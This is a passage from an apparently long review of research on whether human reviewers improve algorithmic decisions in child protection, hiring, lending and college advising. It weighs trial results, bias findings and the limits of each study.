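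Grimon and Mills think workers may have been estimating benefit, at least roughly. But nobody observed *B* for any child, and the workers also had to follow legal rules about which allegations justify an investigation. They must visit a child with no history if someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and they must not visit over an allegation that would not count as abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history.

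### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial used random assignment to compare decisions workers made alone with decisions they made with the algorithm's help. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate the results of decisions made by the algorithm alone.

The researchers considered a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, and applied it to the group whose workers had no score. Where the workers' decision matched the rule, the hospital records already showed the outcome. Where workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. Where workers had not investigated a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range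 of values for how much a visit might have helped.

Assisted decisions did slightly better than this generous version of the algorithm under the values the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence that assisted decisions beat the human alone, but weaker evidence of complementarity, which requires them to beat the algorithm alone as well. The score tested also ignored the allegation, and a stronger algorithm that used the allegation would be harder to beat.

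A related calculation tested whether the county should investigate every child with a score of 20. Among such children whom workers dismissed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the workers had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above if they could see it. Workers who could see the score had apparently already found most of the high-scoring children in serious trouble, so requiring an investigation for each of them would have added many visits for little gain. Allegheny's default may have helped more because workers there had previously missed more of these cases, although the studies measure harm too differently to be sure.

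The trial's results on equality are much less certain than its results on health. The estimates imply that access to the score cut the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how a statistical command handled the data. The trial also included only 170 Black children. When workers had no score, low-scoring Black children were far more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. This difference nearly disappeared when workers had the score, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

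Grimon and Mills can estimate more reliably whom the algorithm would have investigated, because that requires only the scores. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without a score. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra visits would have reduced harm further, but this is again an estimate, because those visits never took place.

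### Do other counties get the same result?

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial that also found benefits. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a risk score with the usual records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. In Colorado, by contrast, workers changed which children they investigated without favouring those with high scores.

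Removal can harm a child who could have stayed safely at home, so more placements are not necessarily an improvement. The fall in later reports of maltreatment is a clearer sign of success, although children in foster care may be reported less often simply because they no longer live with their families. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Their trial, like the Colorado one, supports giving staff a score while leaving them free to disagree with it, but it does not show how the score would have performed without staff.

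The effects can also be small and short-lived. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limit, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some cases to a gentler form of assessment. It did not affect higher-risk cases, and the effects faded after the first months. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because morning and afternoon meetings handled somewhat different reports, and the researchers lacked exact meeting times from before the tool was introduced. Vaithianathan's centre develops tools of this kind, which if anything makes the modest result more credible.

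### Why might this work better than bail?

Hotline workers can hear directly relevant information that the Colorado score did not use, such as a caller's description of a child's untreated injuries or a parent's recent relapse. The judges in the mid-Atlantic study, who usually decided from a written report, had less information of this kind.

Hotline workers also have to explain themselves to colleagues. The Colorado teams needed unanimous agreement, and in Allegheny at least two people review each report and often consult others in the room. A colleague can challenge a hunch before it becomes a decision, which may be why team review is attractive. In Colorado, larger teams achieved more equal results on some measures when they used the score, but managers had not assigned team sizes at random.

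The purpose of the decision may matter as much as the setting. Detention prevents almost all of the misconduct that a bail score predicts, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing. Ranking defendants by risk is therefore close to ranking them by how much misconduct detention would prevent. In child protection, an investigation helps some endangered children far more than others, so a worker has more to judge after reading the score than a bail judge does.

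No study has changed one of these conditions while keeping the rest the same, so their separate importance is unknown. The first condition may not last. Colorado's tool could not use the text of new reports because it never reached the servers that calculated the scores, but a language model that could read the reports would probably remove much of the workers' advantage. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies may do better by withholding some information from the algorithm, so that workers continue to contribute something distinct. Their trial did not test that idea, since every team that saw a score saw the same limited kind. An agency that withheld the allegation from a much stronger model could preserve its workers' role but miss children whom the model would have identified.

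## What happens when recruiters can overrule a hiring algorithm?

Recruiters, like child protection workers, often have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. An interview can show how clearly an applicant explains a problem, or why they left their last job. But *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), one of the largest field studies of hiring, found that managers who overruled a test more often than others hired people who left sooner. The study used records from 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work.

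The median worker at these firms stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning. The company that sold the test had matched earlier workers' answers to their later performance. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour as well as the résumé and interview, and could hire anyone they preferred.

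The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. Workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after adjustment for location and hiring date. Recruiters therefore seem to have made better hiring decisions with the test than without it, at least in firms that chose to buy it.

### What an exception can reveal

After testing began, the records covered 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one in the same pool unhired. A yellow hire counted as one exception for each green applicant left unhired, and a red hire as one for each green or yellow applicant left unhired. A manager's exception rate is their total number of exceptions divided by the most they could have made.

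Suppose a manager has four green and four yellow applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over two greens for the one yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring three yellows and passing over all four greens would have counted as 12, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/12, or 17%. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with different mixes of applicants.

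A single exception does not reveal whether the manager knew something useful or was simply wrong. To separate the two, the researchers modelled a manager who values each applicant at

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleading good impression, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to *b*. The manager cannot observe *a* directly but gets some private information about it from the interview.

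If *k* is zero, managers depart from the test only when the interview gives them a good enough reason. Those with better private information will make more exceptions and hire better workers. If *k* is large, managers make exceptions for reasons unrelated to the job, and their hires get worse. So if managers who make many exceptions hire people who leave sooner, bias or error must explain some of those exceptions, though the same managers may still have some useful information.

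### Did the exceptions pay off?

The average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points between managers. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above the average hired workers who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. The 6% figure comes from comparing managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants.

Exceptions also seem to have removed much of the test's benefit. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

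Nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem again. But managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired the same person later. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could have been chance.

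In data on output per hour from six firms, covering 62,427 workers, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. This is evidence against the possibility that they were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The main weakness is that the records show hires but not job offers. A manager who offered jobs to every green applicant, was turned down and then hired a yellow would seem to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where refusals are a less likely explanation. But some managers may have been worse at persuading good applicants to accept.

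Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another, not with the test alone, so their results suggest that managers who often overrule the test should do so less, but cannot show that banning exceptions would be best. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone choosing an engineer for their own team may judge better, because the work is more complex and they will see how the person performs.

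### Do recruiters narrow the gap between women and men?

How long workers stay does not show whether applicants had equal access to the jobs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined access at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about each vacancy. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen an algorithm's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

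The researchers divided the share of available women selected for a job by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means women were selected at 80% of the rate for men. For the algorithm alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact the algorithm's top-ranked candidates, and as many of them as the recruiter had contacted.

| Arrangement | Vacancies | Ratio of women's to men's selection rate |
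|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recommendations alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who consulted the recommendations | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the list reduced its imbalance. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they contacted from it and 0.876 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together are fairer than either alone.

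There is fairly good evidence that recruiters were more balanced than the recommendations, but only weak evidence that consulting the recommendations helped them. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The algorithm's top candidates were slightly more balanced for vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, with a ratio of 0.710 compared with an implied ratio of roughly 0.68 where they didn't. Differences between the vacancies could therefore explain much of the recruiters' improvement from 0.813 to 0.854. The paper's text gives that improvement as 0.063, but its averages differ by only 0.041.

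Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender from recruiters. Recruiters who can see that an applicant is a woman might behave differently. The researchers identified gender from candidates' own reports or, where those were missing, from first names. They calculated the ratios across all the women and men in the database, without checking who was qualified for each job. In a month with many vacancies for electricians, a ratio below 1 may partly reflect how few women are electricians.

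Jobindex has no data on whom employers eventually hired. But recruiters who contacted a more balanced group of candidates received slightly more positive replies, so there was no sign that balance made the matches worse.

### Reviewers who pass bias on

Experiments with deliberately biased advice are less encouraging. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' earnings depended on the applicants' results.

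The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work without AI, with a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or with a "fair" AI that did not. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both systems equally, so the warning apparently made little difference.

Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by accepting every recommendation.

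The biased advice still changed who was chosen. Participants favoured women without AI but discriminated against them with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared but bias by nationality remained. Recommendations that sway only a few decisions can still create a gap if they always favour the same group. An employer that sees its staff reject many recommendations could therefore wrongly conclude that the staff are filtering out the bias.

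Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as without one. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Reviewers can also follow biased advice much more closely. In a résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave people recommendations from an AI with racial preferences. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that participants chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people working without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

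The 90% is a maximum, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% in the European study. Automation bias may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of candidates. If two applicants seem equally good, a reviewer has no obvious reason to reject the one the AI prefers. Each decision can then look reasonable even though the same group keeps losing, and the pattern would be visible only when many decisions are compared.

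These experiments are better evidence than the Jobindex study about how biased advice affects a reviewer, because the researchers controlled the advice. But the Jobindex recruiters were doing their normal work and could search for candidates beyond those they were shown. That freedom may matter, since the candidates they found themselves were the most balanced group in the study.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hires

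Employers sometimes try to prevent bias by requiring an algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of women and men. US law prohibits quotas for final hires, so companies tend to apply such policies earlier in the process. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that a balanced shortlist can have little effect even when the hiring manager is unbiased.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for four jobs, and the two groups are equally qualified on average. The algorithm shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. To get onto the list, a man has to be in the top seventh of men, but a woman only has to be in the top third of women. The shortlisted women will therefore have lower scores on average.

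If the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the four people hired will be the four highest scorers among the original 100. On average 30% of them will be women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, women will get half of the jobs on average. Between these extremes, the more closely the two rankings agree, the less the balanced shortlist increases the share of women hired.

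Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of nearly 800,000 applicants to eight US technology companies to estimate how closely screeners and hiring managers agree, and found an average correlation of 0.43. They then simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were in the minority. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who got through the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, women's final share was 36%.

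In the simulation, women's share fell from 50% to 41% without any bias from managers, so a company that saw such a fall could be wrong to blame them. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest an algorithm that looks for strong candidates whom the manager would probably overlook. In their simulations, this substantially increased the share of women without much loss of quality, though they have not tested it in live hiring.

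If two algorithms predict job performance equally well, the one that agrees less with the manager is more useful, because it adds information the manager lacks. Many employers instead train their screening software to imitate recruiters' past decisions, because records of those decisions are easier to get than data on job performance.

### Applicants whom no recruiter considers

Overrides cannot help applicants whom an algorithm screens out before a recruiter sees them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied such applicants using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose short online games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a model compared the applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees.

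On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count this as rejection because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read. The data do not include employers' own decisions, so employers may have considered some of these applicants anyway. Earlier research cited in the paper found that when there are fewer applications, recruiters may shortlist 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm ranks in the bottom half.

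When many employers use the same vendor, one person can be turned away repeatedly. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could affect every application to its clients in that time. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time.

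Some applicants may be weaker candidates for most jobs, in which case separate human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and there was no excess of applicants rejected everywhere. But the researchers had tried to make the applications equally appealing, so few candidates were consistently weak. The comparison therefore does not establish that sharing a vendor caused all of the excess that Bommasani and colleagues found.

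A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants had a chance with other employers. The researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. The difficulty was finding the right employers. Applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them to below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

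The early filter also affected racial groups differently. Across all employers, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 level below which US regulators generally look more closely. But about 11% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true extent is uncertain.

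A recruiter who reviewed only the recommended candidates could treat each of them fairly and never notice this disparity. To find it, an employer would need to compare recommendation rates for each job and have someone review a sample of the people the algorithm rejected.

### When AI conducts the interview and a person decides

AI can also collect information and leave the hiring decision to a recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The jobs were in entry-level customer service in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

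Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. More of them started work and stayed in the job, and those hired were no less productive. In an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report that professional recruiters had not predicted this result. The AI's interviews were more consistent and seem to have drawn out more relevant information. If recruiters had merely become more lenient, retention and productivity would probably have fallen.

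About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review AI interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. People made every hiring decision, so the experiment cannot show whether they decided better than an algorithm would have from the same interviews.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested what happens when recruiters receive an AI's assessment of candidates' interviews. On a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each candidate's résumé and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report rating the skills shown in the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without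 knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

The final interview was passed by 46% of the candidates chosen with the help of the report, compared with 29% of the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anything from about one to 34 percentage points. Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger interview ratings. They overrode one algorithm's score because they had better information from another, which is a more promising basis for an override than a general impression.

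The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study could learn things in an interview that the questionnaire had missed. A recruiter who reads an AI's report on an interview the AI conducted has fewer independent grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

AI interviews can also shrink the pool of applicants. In Aka and colleagues' experiments, about 75% of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview did not complete it. In a separate experiment they cite, by Avery and colleagues (2026), requiring an AI-evaluated interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out, so a recruiter who later tried to balance the shortlist would have fewer of them to choose from.

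## Does loan officers' discretion widen or narrow access to credit?

Loan officers often help assemble the file that an algorithm scores, so they can affect who gets credit well before anyone approves or refuses an application. Findings about their discretion therefore depend partly on which stage of lending a study examines. US banks that automated their paperwork lent more to Black-owned firms. But minority mortgage applicants did better, and repaid more reliably, when they worked with a minority loan officer.

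### What people still do in an automated mortgage decision

Automated underwriting uses software to judge whether a loan application meets set standards of risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes how it works for most US mortgages. A loan officer first checks the applicant's credit score and asks about income and savings, and may discourage someone who seems unlikely to qualify. Applicants who continue supply pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, and the officer helps them complete the form. The software, which can't use race or neighbourhood, then estimates the risk of default from facts such as late payments, savings, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and debt payments relative to income.

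An underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision. The underwriter may refuse a loan the software recommended if the applicant's income can't be verified, or approve one it did not recommend if the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. Lenders also add stricter rules, called overlays, such as a higher savings requirement. An overlay overrides the software as a matter of policy, so the employee who applies it may have no discretion.

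Lenders departed from the software's recommendation in 9% of nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. They refused 7% of the applicants it recommended and approved about 40% of those it did not recommend. Because the software recommended most applicants, roughly seven in ten of these departures were refusals.

### How much of the gap could be bias?

The table shows how much more often each group was turned down than white applicants, in percentage points.

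| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendations | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lenders' decisions | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' decisions, same recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' decisions, same recommendation and similar recorded risk | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The first two rows compare the algorithm alone with the assisted decision. The gap between Black and white applicants would have been almost as wide if lenders had always followed the software. Lenders approved many people whom the software had turned down, which would have narrowed the 8.5-point gap to about 4.5 points if they had treated everyone with the same recommendation alike. But they refused Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same recommendation, which widened the gap again.

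Recorded risk explains much of that difference in treatment. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants to the same lender with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, the gap for Black applicants fell to two percentage points. The gap appeared in both kinds of override, with Black applicants 1.8 points more likely to be refused after a favourable recommendation and 3.0 points more likely after an unfavourable one. Using a similar comparison, Alicia Munnell and colleagues (1996) found a gap of about eight points in Boston in the early 1990s.

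In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that risks missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points. One reason for this conclusion is that the software turned down Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Because the software does not use race, it must have used other information missing from their data, such as savings.

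Lenders that were strict with white applicants had the largest unexplained gaps. For Black applicants, the gap was 3.8 points at the strictest third of large lenders and 0.7 at the most lenient third. Stricter lenders' loans went bad less often, which suggests that their extra rules screened out some risk. Online lenders, whose customers never meet an officer in person, had gaps at least as large as those at other lenders.

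This is fairly strong evidence that prejudice at the final decision causes only a small part of the overall gap. But two points is about 13,500 refusals of Black applicants over the two years, and the data cannot show how many of those involved unequal treatment.

### Unequal access without a biased officer

The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants. Some of that difference may come from earlier discrimination, for example if someone unfairly lost a job and then fell behind on a credit card. Software that reads credit records accurately will still refuse Black applicants more often, and a reviewer who corrects only its mistakes will leave most of the gap in refusals.

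Overlays can have a similar effect. A lender that demands more savings from everyone will refuse more people from groups with less wealth, even if its staff apply the rule identically. Bhutta and colleagues point out that such rules may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the loss from a default.

Software that makes lending decisions without people can also judge some groups inaccurately. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform that approved and priced personal loans without human involvement. Across 79,251 loans made in 2019, those to women earned 9.1% a year and those to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

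The platform's model probably overestimated women's risk, so women paid too much, and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so they paid relatively little. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers tested this explanation with a model they built from the same data. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the errors but broken US fair-lending law. A loan officer reviewing one file at a time would probably not have noticed either pattern.

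### Help before the software sees the file

The two-point gap in mortgage refusals excludes people who withdrew or never finished their applications. It is also based on the file as recorded, although an officer's help can change what goes into it. Lenders often attributed their extra refusals of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Among people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly ten percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say they had to redo paperwork because of processing delays.

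Frame, Huang and colleagues (2022) examined this earlier stage in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* by matching about 5.65 million home-purchase applications to the officers who handled them. They inferred officers' race and ethnicity from their names and workplaces. About 15% of officers belonged to a minority, mostly Hispanic, Asian or Black, compared with 39% of the US labour force.

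When the loan officer was white, minority applicants were 2.1 percentage points less likely to complete an application than similar white applicants at the same branch. The gap was 1.5 percentage points smaller with minority officers.

The researchers then separated completed applications by how clear the software's answer was. They classed a case as "high-discretion" if lenders approved fewer than 90% of applications with the same software result. About 14% of completed applications met this definition. In these cases, minority applicants with white officers were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be approved than similar white applicants, and the gap was 1.2 points smaller with minority officers. When the software gave a clear answer, the officer's race made no detectable difference to approval.

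Over the whole process, minority applicants with white officers were 5.0 percentage points less likely to get a loan, and the gap was roughly half as large with minority officers. Because applicants and officers may choose each other, Frame and colleagues also used work schedules to estimate the effect. For example, if minority officers had recently handled many of a branch's Tuesday applications, someone who applied on a Tuesday was more likely to get a minority officer, whatever the quality of the application. The estimated benefit was slightly larger by this method, so such choices are unlikely to explain the result.

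Minority officers did not achieve this by lending to riskier borrowers. In a separate set of government-insured loans, minority borrowers with white officers defaulted 1.8 percentage points more often than similar white borrowers, but those with minority officers did not. In the published version, Frame, Huang and colleagues (2025) again report more loans and fewer defaults among minority borrowers with minority officers.

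The researchers' explanation is that some officers understand certain applicants' circumstances better, and so know, for instance, when a second source of income is worth documenting. Most of the benefit came when officer and applicant belonged to the same racial or ethnic group. But among white officers, the more experienced also had better results with minority borrowers, so officers may be able to learn some of the skill.

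### What happened when banks automated the paperwork

A lender can also try to narrow the gap by automating routine processing. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies this in the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in 2020 to help small firms through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government set the terms and guaranteed full repayment. Lenders received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first. Because they bore no credit risk, fear of default could not justify favouring white-owned firms.

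Highly automated online lenders made 17% of the loans but 54% of those to Black-owned firms. These lenders differed from banks in many ways, so a better test comes from smaller banks that handed their processing to an outside software provider during the programme. Black-owned firms had received 4.4% of these banks' loans. After automation, that share rose by six percentage points relative to comparable banks that had not automated. The automation covered tasks such as taking in applications and checking payrolls, and did not predict default.

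Howell and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that automation lowers the cost of processing small loans. Lenders earned a 5% fee on these loans, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750, which might not cover hours of staff time. Black-owned firms tended to receive smaller loans, so cheaper processing helped them more. The second is that an automated lender can serve places where it has no branch. The third is that automation gives employees fewer chances to favour some applicants over others.

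When the researchers compared loans of similar size to similar firms in the same areas, the effect of automation fell from 6 points to 4.3, so cost, reach and type of business explain less than a third of the change at these banks. They explain much more of the difference between types of lender. Black-owned firms were 40 points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from an online lender, but only 12 points more likely after the same adjustments.

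The remaining gap could have causes other than bias, but two results make bias more plausible. First, automation had a larger effect in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, measured by, for example, racist internet searches and implicit bias tests. Second, when the online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random, online lenders treated Black-owned firms no differently from similar firms. Black-owned firms sent to conventional lenders, however, were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all.

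Human handling very probably narrowed access in this programme. But the staff had little to contribute, because eligibility was simple and repayment didn't matter to the lender. In ordinary lending, an employee may know something useful about whether a borrower will repay.

### Can discretion improve a credit model?

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, in effect giving them a short loan with each order. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit. The others continued to see only the fixed recommendation.

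Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments. The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. Suppliers might know these customers from visits or regular orders. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

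Discretion worsened repayment among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted that risk to win business, because those with discretion also had a much larger rise in orders. The published abstract of Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) likewise reports lower credit risk overall and more orders.

Letting suppliers adjust credit with a slider did not increase the total amount of credit. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Discretion therefore widened access for some firms that the model had underrated, but narrowed it for others.

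The experiment compares more discretion with less, so it can't show that people did better than the algorithm would have alone. Even before the slider, suppliers' lending often differed greatly from the recommended limit. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The algorithm and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. A complicated application is therefore a poor reason in itself to prefer a person's judgement. The person also needs relevant information that the model lacks and an incentive to use it well.

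Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, which studies a small-business lender whose officers see an AI recommendation before deciding. Officers added more profit when they used information that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Encouraging officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically may also help. Loan officers in a field experiment by Tian Lu made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do so (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

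Credit2B's model dates from 2017, and even then suppliers could add little to its assessment of a private firm with a social media account. Staff could probably add even less to the assessment of a current language model that could read the supplier's own emails and notes. Better prediction would not replace the officer who helps an applicant find a missing pay slip, though software might take over some of that work too.

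## What does human judgement add in admissions, advising and grading?

Loan officers can help applicants before anyone makes a decision, and college advisers do similar work. Software can identify students who are likely to drop out, but finding out why often takes a conversation, so advisers have a good chance of learning something that isn't in the algorithm's data. Admissions officers and teachers have less chance of this, because they work mainly from documents that software can often process too.

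### What do college advisers know that the software does not?

Georgia State University took part in a trial of intensive advising at eleven institutions, starting with students who entered in 2016. It randomly assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. The trained advisers had software that estimated each student's academic risk. They also reviewed degree plans regularly and had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. After four years, their students had earned six more credits on average and had slightly better grades, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher.

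The trial tested the software, the training and the smaller caseloads together, so it can't show how much the advisers' judgement contributed. None of the other institutions had significant positive results, and many had trouble keeping advisers.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined the Georgia State advisers' logs to see whether the advisers had used their judgement to match actions to students, drawing on facts that administrative records lacked. The logs covered 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 actions the advisers took, such as correcting a student's timetable or warning about slow progress towards a degree.

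The advisers' notes contain many such facts. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so all their classes had to be close together. Another was staying with friends and family while their mother looked for somewhere to live. Two students wanted to put off a mathematics course. The adviser agreed for one, because that student had taken summer classes before and could take the course in summer, but urged the other to take it that autumn, because that student needed the credits to stay on track. Two students with the same risk score can therefore need opposite advice, much as two children at equal risk can differ in how much an investigation would help them.

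Some of the information the advisers used was less private. By far the most common reason they gave for telling a student to book an appointment was that the student had missed one or never made one, which software could easily track.

### Why is the evidence of benefit only suggestive?

Schechtman and colleagues say that an adviser's action shows expertise if it meets three conditions. It has to help the student, the adviser has to have chosen it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information has to be part of why it helped. The researchers prove that records of actions and results can never establish all of this by themselves, so they tested a weaker condition. Let *X* be the facts in a student's record, *A* whether the adviser took a certain action, and *Y* a later result, such as a high grade average that term. If the action has no effect and advisers choose it without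 useful private information, then

*A* ⟂ *Y* | *X*,

which means that among students with the same record, those who received the action do neither better nor worse than those who did not. The researchers paired students with nearly identical records and randomly swapped the actions within pairs many times. If the real data looked unusual beside the swapped versions, then the action was related to students' results in a way that the records could not explain.

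Five of the 20 types of action passed this test. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using outside information. But this figure includes every action of those five types, even any that an adviser took as a matter of routine.

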